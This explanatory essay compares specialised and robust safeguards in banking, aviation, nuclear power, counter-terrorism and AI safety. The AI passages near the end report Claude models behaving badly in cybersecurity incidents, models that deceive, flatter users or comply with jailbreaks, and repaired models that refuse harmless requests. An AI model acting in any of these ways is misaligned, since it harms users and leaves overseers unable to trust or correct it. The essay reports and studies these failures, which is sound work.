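The weights work well if they rank the risks correctly. But the recent records used for ratings and risk models contained no nationwide fall in American house prices like the one that began in 2006. A bank that held only top-rated mortgage securities could satisfy the weighted rule with capital equal to 1.6% of its assets, so a 2% fall in the value of those securities would make it insolvent. The weights also encouraged banks to buy these securities by requiring so little capital for them.

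Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, then both at the Bank of England, argued for simpler rules in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of sight stays roughly constant, without calculating wind speed or spin. Bank regulation had grown more complex, from 30 pages in the first Basel agreement to 616 in the third. Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 large banks that failed or survived in the 2008 financial crisis. The survivors had entered it with clearly higher leverage ratios (more capital relative to total assets), but the two groups' risk-weighted capital ratios differed little.

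*Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a larger Bank of England study by David Aikman and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. It examined 116 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted ratio at predicting which banks would fail. A short series of yes-or-no questions could also do about as well as a standard statistical model that used more information. In separate tests of ways to set capital requirements, simple methods sometimes beat complex ones, especially when data were scarce or extreme losses were relatively common. A complex method has more numbers to estimate, so with few data it is more likely to fit coincidences in the past that won't recur.

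These results show which measure gave the better warning in 2006, but they don't establish which would make the better rule. Most of the banks outside North America had no leverage limit at the time, so they had little reason to manipulate the ratio. Once regulators set a limit, banks have a reason to find ways around it. American deposit-taking banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, and some, including Washington Mutual, failed anyway. The 116 banks also went through the same crisis, so their outcomes are not independent evidence.

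After the crisis, regulators kept the risk weights and added a leverage ratio of 3%. The main argument against relying on the leverage ratio is that it can encourage banks to take more risk. In the table, government bonds and risky company loans require the same £3 billion, but the loans pay more interest, so a bank whose capital only just meets the leverage requirement can raise its income by selling bonds and making riskier loans. Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan, in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2020), found signs of this in the United States. Banks subject to a new leverage rule moved into riskier securities than comparable banks not subject to it, starting around when regulators completed the rule in 2014.

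The rule can also cause trouble in an emergency, when investors sell government bonds and want banks to buy them. In the spring of 2020, as the pandemic disrupted the market for US government debt, the Federal Reserve let large banks exclude these bonds and their deposits at the central bank from the calculation for a year.

American regulators permanently eased the leverage rule in November 2025. The eight largest banking groups had needed a leverage ratio of 5%, and their deposit-taking subsidiaries 6%. The new rule requires 3% plus half of each group's existing surcharge for its importance to the financial system, and caps the addition for subsidiaries at one percentage point. The regulators estimated that required capital would fall by about $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the parent groups, but by more than $200 billion for the subsidiaries. They wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop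 that seldom determines how much capital a bank needs, so that banks would be freer to trade government bonds. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who opposed the change, doubted that banks would use the freedom this way and expected them to favour payments to shareholders and more profitable business.

Both sides can accept the 2006 evidence, but they disagree over how often the blunt rule should determine a bank's behaviour. A high leverage ratio gives more protection when the risk weights are wrong, but discourages banks from holding safe assets in the years when the weights are roughly right. A low one does little harm in those years, but protects against only the worst errors in the weights.

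### A door that kept the captain out

After hijackers took over the cockpits of four American airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could withstand force and gunfire. The designers also planned for pilots losing consciousness. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside can enter an emergency code that unlocks the door after a short delay unless someone in the cockpit refuses. Pilots need to be able to refuse because hijackers might force a crew member to reveal the code.

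On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door and set the aircraft to descend. The captain called, knocked and seems to have tried to break the door down. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, and all 150 people on board died. The French air accident investigators concluded in their 2016 final report that the door's resistance to intruders had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash.

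The influenza strategy and the sea defences at Fukushima gave too little protection against what came, whereas the door actively prevented a possible rescue. In the running example, suppose that safeguard S caused one extra failure for every five unanticipated ones, instead of stopping one in five. Its net share stopped would be

0.98(1 − q) − 0.20q = 0.98 − 1.18q,

which equals the 0.85 of safeguard R when q is 11%. The break-even share therefore falls from 17% to 11%. A designer who assumes that a safeguard can at worst be useless against a surprise will overestimate how many surprises it can tolerate.

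An ordinary cockpit door might not have saved flight 9525. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir flight 990 to the relief co-pilot's actions at the controls, a finding that Egypt disputed. The captain got back into the cockpit and tried to recover the aircraft, but it still crashed.

The French investigators did not recommend a different lock. Any lock has to give someone the final decision. Letting the person inside refuse entry allows a murderous pilot to keep everyone out, but a code that overrides the refusal would also work for a hijacker who had it. The investigators focused on pilots' health instead. Their recommendations included clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality and protection against the loss of income that discourages pilots from reporting an illness. European rules later required airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before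 hiring them and to give them access to a support programme.

Within days of the Germanwings crash, the European aviation regulator recommended that two people always be in the cockpit, which was already standard practice in the United States. In 2016 it let airlines decide whether to keep the practice after assessing the risks, and the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, ended it in 2017. Critics had argued that the practice made hijacking easier because it kept the cockpit door open longer and gave more people access to the cockpit.

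A fair judgement of the doors has to include the hijackings they prevented, which nobody can count. Mark Stewart and John Mueller made a rough estimate in *A risk and cost-benefit assessment of United States aviation security measures* (2008). They assumed that attacks would kill 300 people a year without the security measures introduced after 2001, and that stronger doors removed about a sixth of that risk. The doors would then save 50 lives a year at a cost of $40 million, or $800,000 per life. On the same assumptions, air marshals cost $180 million per life saved.

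If the estimate of 50 lives a year is right, the American doors would have to contribute to a disaster the size of flight 9525 every three years to cause as many deaths as they prevent. But the estimate rests on two assumptions, the 300 and the sixth. Passengers are also more likely to fight back now, and airports screen them more strictly, though stricter screening may have moved some attacks elsewhere. Either change could explain part of the fall in hijackings. Even if the doors saved only ten lives a year, they could offset one such crash every 15 years, so keeping them is a reasonable choice.

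### Did anyone see it coming?

The four safeguards failed in different ways, and the remedies have little in common.

| Field | Expected failure | What came | Effect of the safeguard | Main change afterwards | Known cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic planning | Influenza | A coronavirus | Little help, and ministers abandoned it | Flexible capabilities for five routes of transmission | About £1 billion |
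| Nuclear power | A wave of up to 6.1 m | A wave of about 13 m | Flooding disabled main and backup systems together | Portable equipment at US plants | Part of more than $4 billion |
| Bank capital | Losses like those in past records | A nationwide fall in house prices | Required too little capital for supposedly safe assets | A leverage ratio beside the risk weights | Less reason to hold safe assets |
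| Aviation | Hijackers outside the cockpit | A murderous pilot inside it | Blocked a possible rescue | Checks and support for pilots | No overall estimate |

In at least three cases, a similar failure had already happened or been calculated. SARS had spread to several countries in 2003, and the influenza strategy mentioned it. In 2013, a pilot for Mozambique's national airline locked his colleague out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing 33 people. TEPCO's trial calculations in 2008 gave a tsunami of up to 10.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, with water reaching 15.7 metres on part of the site. In the 2011 tsunami, the water reached about 15.5 metres.

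TEPCO responded to the 2008 figures by asking for more studies. Its staff later said that there was no record of a very large earthquake off Fukushima and that the models needed checking. The National Research Council found the lack of urgency puzzling, because TEPCO had acted promptly on new information about earthquakes. After an earthquake in 2007, it had built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and installed a fire system that could also pump water into the reactors. Both helped its staff in 2011, although it had built them with earthquakes in mind.

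For the choice between S and R, a failure counts as anticipated only if it has influenced the design. Some of these organisations might have done well with a specialised safeguard if they had updated it sooner. The National Research Council took the need for such updates as the main lesson of Fukushima, and Hallett wants the government to reassess its emergency strategy thoroughly at least every three years. But neither updates nor reassessments would help against a failure that comes without warning.

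### The years without an inquiry

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, and the disasters that get past a specialised safeguard are often ones its designers didn't anticipate. Suppose 5% of failures are unanticipated. Out of 1,000 failures, safeguard S lets through 19 of the 950 anticipated ones and 40 of the 50 unanticipated ones, so 68% of the failures that get past S are unanticipated. R would have let through 150 of the 1,000, but someone who studied only the 59 that got past S would probably conclude that the designers had prepared for the wrong thing and should have chosen R.

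Fukushima shows how easily people overlook safety successes. When the earthquake struck, the eleven reactors running at four Japanese plants all shut down automatically, and the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi ran until the tsunami arrived. If the tsunami had been only 5 metres high, few people outside the industry would remember any of this. The influenza strategy has no such overlooked successes, because Britain had no severe influenza pandemic between 2011 and 2020. The case against it rests on the strategy's own assumptions as well as on Covid.

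The same bias can hide the costs of robust safeguards. If the portable pumps in America stay in storage for 40 years, no one will investigate whether the money would have saved more lives elsewhere. Similarly, no one investigates when a bank chooses a riskier loan over government bonds because both require the same amount of capital.

A fairer comparison would include organisations that came through safely and years in which nothing unusual happened. The bank studies cover survivors as well as failures, but they use data from 2006 because a crisis followed. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (2000), by Arturo Estrella, Sangkyun Park and Stavros Peristiani, uses American data from 1988 to 1993. The leverage ratio predicted failures within one or two years as well as the risk-weighted ratio did, but the risk-weighted ratio was more accurate over longer periods. Many American banks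 failed in those years too, so this was hardly a calm period, but the risk-weighted ratio had an advantage that the 2006 data alone would not reveal.

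## Does an opponent who chooses the failure change the answer?

If nobody is trying to cause a failure, the share of unanticipated failures, q, is the same whichever safeguard the designer chooses. With an opponent, q can depend on that choice. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) gives the example of an American programme that screened containers at the ports that ship 80% of the containers entering the country. The programme might greatly improve security against attackers who kept using those ports but be useless against any who moved to the ports that ship the other 20%.

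A designer facing an opponent who chooses the failure can't estimate q and then pick the safeguard that suits it, because the choice of safeguard changes q. Mathematicians call this a game, because each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

A 2006 US government assessment of bioterrorism used expert estimates of how likely attackers were to choose each course of action. But if the government then stockpiled a vaccine against the most likely disease, attackers could switch to another, and the estimates would be out of date. A model in a National Academies report instead assumes that attackers will observe any large defensive investment and react to it. It searches for the investments that minimize the maximum expected damage.

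### Two routes of attack

In the running example, suppose all anticipated failures come by route A and all unanticipated ones by route B. Safeguard S is built for route A. The designer could also build its mirror image for route B, but can operate only one safeguard at a time.

| Safeguard | Stopped on route A | Stopped on route B | Stopped if the opponent picks the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
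| S, built for route A | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| Mirror image of S, built for route B | 20% | 98% | 20% |
| One of these two, chosen by a secret coin toss | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| R | 85% | 85% | 85% |

An opponent who sees S takes route B, so S stops only 20% of attacks, while R stops 85%. AI defences that did well on fixed sets of attacks have also proved weaker against opponents who adapt. The objection that maximin focuses on a worst case that may be very unlikely is much weaker when someone is looking for that case.

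The coin toss works because the opponent doesn't know which route is well guarded. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such randomising has a remarkable property in zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Let aᵢⱼ be the share stopped when the defender uses safeguard i and the opponent takes route j. The defender picks each safeguard with probability xᵢ, and the opponent picks each route with probability yⱼ. According to von Neumann's minimax theorem,

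max over x of (min over y of Σ xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ) = min over y of (max over x of Σ xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ).

The defender commits to a set of probabilities first on the left side, and the opponent commits first on the right. By the theorem, both orders give the same result. The order does matter when neither side randomises. A defender who has only S and its mirror image then stops 20% of attacks if the opponent sees the safeguard before choosing a route, and 98% if the defender sees the route before choosing the safeguard. When both sides randomise, the defender stops 59% of attacks in either order.

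A defender who chooses between defences by coin toss can tell everyone about the toss, as long as the result stays secret. This suits patrols and spot checks, which can change every day, but not walls, which an opponent can see.

In this example, the coin toss is still much worse than R. If each specialised safeguard stops a share x of attacks on the route it wasn't built for, the coin toss stops (0.98 + x)/2 of attacks. This exceeds R's 0.85 only if x is above 0.72, and few people would call a safeguard that effective on both routes specialised. The defender would also have to pay for two safeguards instead of one.

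### When is switching too expensive?

Most physical defences are visible and stay in place for years, so the defender in effect moves first. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, describe such games as an established tool in security.

The opponent may find it hard to change routes after seeing the defence. Let a successful attack be worth 1 to an opponent already prepared for route A, and let switching to route B reduce the expected gain by t. Against S, route A gives an expected gain of 0.02 and route B gives 0.80 − t. The opponent switches only if t is less than 0.78. If t is larger, S stops 98% of attacks and is better than R.

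Opponents will differ in how much they lose by switching. If q is the share of attacks by opponents whose t is below 0.78, the break-even share is again one in six. The designer now has to estimate how many opponents would find switching worthwhile, which may be easier than imagining every possible failure.

Strengthening S on route A can reduce the share of attacks it stops overall. With t = 0.5, the opponent switches to route B, where S stops 20% of attacks. A weaker version that stopped 60% on route A would give the opponent an expected gain of 0.40 there, compared with 0.30 on route B. The opponent would therefore stay on route A, and the weaker safeguard would stop three times as many attacks.

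Displacement is less of a problem if the new attacks do less harm. Suppose the opponent can switch routes freely and wants to do as much harm as possible, and an attack by route B does a tenth as much harm as one by route A. Under S, the opponent does best by taking route B, and the expected harm is 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08. Under R, the opponent takes route A, and the expected harm is 0.15. S is the better choice as long as an attack by route B does less than about 19% as much harm as one by route A. Bier notes that occasional small attacks can be a sign that a defence is working.

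A robust safeguard may also deter attacks altogether. If the opponent loses 0.2 by making any attack, attacking R isn't worthwhile, because the expected gain is only 0.15, but attacking S by route B is worthwhile if switching takes little effort. But some opponents respond to a stronger defence by trying harder. In the model in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007), more spending on defence can either raise or lower the attacker's effort, because it makes each attack less likely to succeed and also less worthwhile.

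### Protecting one site or all of them

Governments usually have to divide a budget rather than choose a single safeguard. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) starts with a case where spending at one site doesn't affect the others. It then adds a general defence, such as border control or intelligence, which protects every site if it succeeds. Two further versions cover threats that are partly natural, such as disease outbreaks, and defenders who don't know which targets the terrorists prefer.

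When an attacker chooses the target, the defender's aim is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that this holds even when the game is not zero-sum. Money for individual sites should therefore go first to the one most attractive to the attacker, until it is no more attractive than the next. After that, the defender has to make both less attractive together, then three, and so on, so each further improvement costs more.

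An invented example shows when spending should shift from individual sites to the general defence. Without any defences, an attack would do £100 million of damage at one site, £50 million at a second and £25 million at each of eight others. Spending £1 million at a site halves the chance that an attack there succeeds. Spending £3 million on the general defence halves that chance at every site.

The first £3 million should go to the two most valuable sites, which brings the expected damage at all ten down to £25 million. Halving it again would cost £10 million site by site but £3 million with the general defence, so all further money should go to the general defence.

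| How the government spends £6 million | Expected damage from the worst attack |
|---|---|
| Equal amounts at all ten sites | £66 million |
| Everything on general defence | £25 million |
| Everything on sites, most attractive first | £20 million |
| £3 million on sites, £3 million on general defence | £12.5 million |

Money is better spent on individual sites when a few are much more attractive to the attacker than the rest, and on a general defence, such as border control, when many are about equally attractive. If n sites are equally attractive, and halving the risk costs s at each site or g through the general defence, the general defence costs less when ns > g. This assumes that each extra million reduces the risk by the same proportion. If each extra border guard reduces it by less than the one before, some of the money should go to the sites instead.

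The general defence is also more valuable if it helps against natural hazards, as a public health service does. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, included both attacks and natural hazards in a study of critical assets in Wisconsin. In some cases, the best allocation was substantially better, by their model's measure, than the one the authorities had used.

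### Why leave some targets undefended?

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) examined a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values each target. The attacker sees the defences and strikes wherever the value of success, multiplied by its probability, is highest. Protecting one target therefore makes attacks on the others more likely. Bier and colleagues found that the defender should sometimes leave a target undefended, and sometimes refuse even free extra protection for a target, because it would push too many attacks elsewhere.

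The case for leaving targets undefended is stronger when there are many of them. Suppose terrorists will attack one of 1,000 similar shopping centres and cause £100 million of damage if they succeed. Barriers cost £80,000 per centre and halve the chance of success. Protecting only some centres achieves nothing, since the attackers can choose an unprotected one. Protecting all of them costs £80 million and reduces the expected damage by at most £50 million, so a government that pays for both the barriers and the damage should protect none.

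Separate owners would make a different choice. Each starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £100 million, which is an expected loss of £100,000. If no other centre has barriers, an owner can avoid nearly all of that loss by spending £80,000 on them. Once every other centre has barriers, the last one without them is certain to be attacked. All 1,000 owners therefore buy barriers and end up £30 million worse off in total, an outcome of what Bier calls a security race.

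Bier used the model to criticise American grants for terrorism preparedness, which guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the money. Under the model, protecting a small state could do harm by diverting attackers to a more valuable target. Officials in small states replied that their citizens had a right to the same protection as everyone else. The model can't settle that disagreement because it includes only total losses, not who bears them.

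In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender also does better by publicising the defences, since this steers attackers away from the most valuable targets. Bier accepts that secrecy can help when the defender can't spread protection evenly. For example, there can't be a fraction of an air marshal on every flight, so it is better to hide which flights have one. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) describes a dilemma for a defender who knows which sites are weak. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage if terrorists attack it, but may also show them that it is weak.

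### Metal detectors at airports

The best-known evidence that terrorists switch methods comes from airport screening. On 5 January 1973, the United States began screening airline passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged this measure more successful than three others, including tighter embassy security and a military strike on Libya.

But a count of hijackings would miss any attacks that moved elsewhere. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, therefore studied several types of international terrorist attack together, using quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts the number of each type of attack from the earlier numbers of every type, so it can detect whether a rise in one tends to go with a fall in another. Intervention analysis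 adds a variable that changes from 0 to 1 when a policy begins. In simplified form,

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₖyₜ₋ₖ + Bzₜ + eₜ,

where yₜ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter t, zₜ shows which policies are in force, and eₜ is whatever the equation can't explain. The matrices A₁ to Aₖ describe how past attacks of each type affect later ones, and B gives the immediate effect of each policy on each type.

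Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings. They interpret this as substitution. Enders explains, in a University of Alabama account of the work, that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so when one kind of attack requires more resources, they turn to similar ones. The fall in diplomatic incidents shows that a safeguard can also reduce attacks it wasn't aimed at.

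The timing is weaker evidence than it may seem. A National Academies history of aviation security records that American airlines had to screen passengers in some way from 1972, so some screening was already in place before the metal detectors arrived in January 1973. The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers, and quarterly figures can't easily separate the effect of that agreement from the effect of the metal detectors. Some other change in world politics could have caused the rise in kidnappings and assassinations.

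In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) re-examined whether airport screening leads groups to switch to other kinds of attack. They looked at groups that had already attacked aviation, because these are the most likely to switch, whereas a worldwide count also includes groups that never planned a hijacking. They argue that displacement is far from inevitable, because studies of ordinary crime often find that prevention also reduces crime nearby.

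Reviewers agree more about whether airport screening reduces hijackings than about whether it shifts attackers to other methods. A summary of a systematic review by Public Safety Canada reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may shift some attacks to other forms, but that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The US Justice Department's ratings site, CrimeSolutions, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. This rating does not show how many lives screening saves once other attacks are included.

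The metal detectors may have been worth having even if some attackers switched to other kinds of attack. They failed only if the extra kidnappings and assassinations did at least as much harm as the hijackings the detectors prevented. Enders and Sandler found that the mix of attacks changed, but that doesn't establish that the harm was as great.

### Most accidents have no opponent

A river doesn't start flooding a different town because engineers have built a dyke. If two towns have equal amounts to lose but one floods nine times as often, most of the money for flood defences should usually go to that town. A planner who treated the river as an opponent would divide the money more evenly and prevent less damage.

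Many safeguards face both accidents and attacks. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, examined what a government can lose by assuming that attackers are fully strategic when they aren't. The same mistake is possible with S and R. Suppose a share z of failures are deliberate, and everyone responsible for them can see the safeguard and switch routes freely. The rest are accidents, 5% of them unanticipated, so S stops 94.1% of those. It then stops

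0.941(1 − z) + 0.20z = 0.941 − 0.741z

of all failures. R stops 85%, so it is the better choice once z exceeds about 12%. If only half of the attackers can switch and the others stay on route A, the threshold rises to about 26%.

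## Can fast adaptation or a combination of safeguards avoid the choice?

In the examples so far, designers choose one safeguard and keep it. They could instead start with a specialised safeguard and correct it whenever a new failure appears, or use several safeguards together. Quick correction works only if people survive the first unexpected failure, and a combination works only if the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason.

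### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harms, while resilience means coping with harms after they occur and learning from them. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better.

One reason is that anticipation requires so much knowledge. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write that preventing a harm requires knowing what it will be, how likely it is and which remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience depends instead on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations. A hospital with spare beds and well-trained nurses can treat the victims of a train crash, a factory fire or a new disease, even if nobody planned for them. The article cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces the risks to a 45-year-old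 factory worker as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This may overstate the benefit of wealth, because good health also makes it easier to earn more.

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) adds that people learn by making mistakes. He argues that if nobody could try anything new without a guarantee against error, the steam engine would never have survived, and people would have fewer chances to find and correct faults.

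But Wildavsky still favoured prevention for the most likely or most dangerous harms, and resilience for the rest. For energy, resilience meant using several sources, so that people could turn to the others if one failed. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) call for more prevention when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. People then have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

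Such a difficulty may be missing from the list of dangers, and trial and error can't reveal it in time. Airlines can learn from a crash because other aircraft keep flying, but a society can't learn from an error that destroys it. Wildavsky's letter suggests in reply that possible harms vastly outnumber those that have happened, so a society that tried to prevent every imaginable catastrophe would have fewer resources to cope with the one that came.

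He also objects to adding extra caution at the end of a risk assessment, because the assessment should already have weighted each harm by how bad it is. The objection is fair if the assessment makes some allowance for unforeseen harms. If it covers only listed harms, extra caution may be the only allowance for unforeseen ones.

### Noticing the change

To recover when a safeguard fails unexpectedly, an organisation has to notice the failure, limit the harm and repair the safeguard. Even developers who are looking for a fault can miss it. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Claude models would behave in the cybersecurity incidents it later reviewed. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

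New conditions can also look familiar. In the video game CoinRun, an AI agent learned to play on levels where the coin was always by the right-hand wall, so its training didn't show whether the goal was the coin or the wall. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Plaut and colleagues let such agents ask a mentor for help on new levels. A simple rule, asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it, worked better than sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations. The researchers had trained the mentor on the new levels, which designers can't do for conditions they haven't foreseen.

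Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to improve an alarm for robots that follow written instructions, such as to put a cube in a bowl. The existing alarm, SAFE, uses the internal state of the AI model that controls the robot to calculate a risk score rₜ at each moment t. It sounds when

rₜ > μₜ + q_α,

where μₜ is a typical score at that moment in earlier successful runs, and q_α is a margin. Operators who can tolerate more false alarms choose a smaller margin.

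The threshold is reliable only if the earlier runs resemble the new ones, because clutter on the table or an unusual instruction can change the scores. Rajaprakash and colleagues therefore added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions when training the alarm and setting its threshold, then tested it under changed conditions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures the alarm caught with the share of its warnings that were correct; a perfect score is 1. π₀, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST are models that control robots.

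| Test | Alarm that always sounds | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π₀ | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π₀ | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π₀-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four tests. But on the real robot with π₀, an alarm that always sounded would have scored higher than either, because more than half of the runs failed. Such an alarm would be useless, since the robot would never finish a task, but the comparison suggests that SAFECAST still missed many failures or raised many false alarms.

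Rajaprakash and colleagues also warn that the alarm may do worse under changes unlike those they added. An alarm can therefore be a specialised safeguard too, and the same unexpected change could make both the alarm and the safeguard it monitors fail.

### What should a system do while it waits for help?

Once a system detects unfamiliar conditions, it can stop, request human input or limit itself to actions known to be safe. A lift can stop at the nearest floor, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers need another safe fallback.

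Letting an AI agent quit a task may barely reduce its helpfulness. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues added an instruction telling agents they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The instruction helps only when an agent recognises that its actions might do harm.

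Asking for help can also reduce the need to learn from disasters. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees in effect try every possible action, which assumes that they can recover from any mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe an algorithm that asks a mentor instead. They prove that its performance approaches the mentor's over time, while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. The algorithm can learn that an action is catastrophic without trying it, which partly answers the objection to trial and error. But it depends on its mentor, who may not understand an unprecedented danger either.

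### Leaving some decisions until later

Designers can make adaptation easier by deciding in advance which parts of a design people can change later. Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, studied a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Engineers have to choose the column's diameter and the size of its heat exchangers before building it, while they are uncertain about the mixture's flow, composition and some of its physical properties. Operators can later adjust the heating and the amount of condensed liquid they return to the column.

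Let x stand for the design, u for the conditions that occur and y for the operators' settings. An adjustable robust design solves

min over x of (max over u of (min over y of F(x, y, u))),

where F is the cost. In other words, the engineers choose a design, the worst conditions for that design occur, and the operators then choose the best settings for those conditions. With a fixed robust design, the engineers have to choose both x and y before they know u.

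Schwientek and colleagues compared these approaches across 28 sets of conditions. Costs in the table are scaled so that 1 is the highest cost among the best designs for the expected conditions. The two figures in each row are for different column designs, because a column that is cheap to build costs more to run. Operating costs for the robust designs are those under the worst conditions.

| Type of design | Lowest building cost | Lowest operating cost |
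|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the expected conditions | 0.339 | 0.902 |
| Robust, with adjustable settings | 0.387 | 0.945 |
| Robust, with fixed settings | 0.504 | 1.253 |

Protecting against all 28 sets of conditions raised the lowest operating cost by 39% with fixed settings, but only 5% with adjustable ones. The five designs tuned to the expected conditions could handle only 11 to 13 of the 28 sets without breaking a technical limit or costing more.

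The price of robustness was zero for the most expensive columns. If the expected conditions occurred, operators could adjust the settings and run an adjustable robust column as cheaply as one tuned to those conditions. When there was less money for construction, robustness still had a price, because better settings couldn't fully compensate for a less suitable column.

The method protects against surprises only within the ranges the engineers specified. It also relies on operators knowing which conditions have occurred, so they still need to notice when something changes.

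### How fast must repairs be?

Suppose four new types of failure appear each year, and each does 1 unit of harm a week until someone fixes it. A robust safeguard that would prevent all of them costs 10 units a year. If each repair takes t weeks, relying on repairs costs 4t units a year, so it is cheaper when

4t < 10, or t < 2.5 weeks.

The time t starts when the failure begins, so if people take two weeks to notice each failure, they have only half a week to repair it. Other assumptions change the limit.

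| Assumption | Relying on repairs is cheaper if t is less than |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 weeks |
| Each repair also costs 1 unit | 1.5 weeks |
| The weekly harm doubles every week | 1.75 weeks |
| The robust safeguard prevents only 85% of new failures, and the others take just as long to repair | 2.9 weeks |

The calculation must use the average repair time, which may be much longer than the typical one. If three repairs take a week each and the fourth takes ten weeks, the total harm is 13 units, more than it would have been with the robust safeguard.

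Fast repair can't prevent harm that occurs before anyone can react. Suppose one in 100 new types of failure does 1,000 units of such harm. With four new types a year, this adds an average of 40 units a year. A robust safeguard that prevented 85% of this harm would avert 34 units a year, more than three times its cost.

### Can AI systems make the repairs?

If AI systems can repair safety failures within days, developers may be able to rely more on adaptation. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) reported that an automated agent had reduced several faults in language models, including political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A larger study for Anthropic's fellows programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), followed in August 2026.

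Chen and colleagues tested ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, invasion of privacy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to raise a small open model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents read earlier research, proposed and tried training methods, and shared their results. Each trial trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

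According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the processors used for training.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In automated audits, where another AI invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns, the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

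The repairs carried over less well when the agents had a narrow target. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, agents that worked on only one benchmark found methods that did not carry over to the others. Some of the resulting models also refused many harmless requests.

Working longer on the same set of benchmarks had limited benefits too. On deception, where a lower audit score is better, the original model scored 7.5, a repair with middling benchmark results scored 5.4, and the repair with the best benchmark results scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four repairs for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

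Some repairs may have made the models less useful. Instruction-following scores fell after the repairs for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's abilities, but their samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to improve a larger model on ten aspects of safety at once. The best acceptable method had an overall safety score of 21.6. The best rejected method scored 48.0, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Improving one aspect of safety rarely made another much worse, so the main trade-off was between safety as a whole and helpfulness.

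Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But nobody has tested whether such repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

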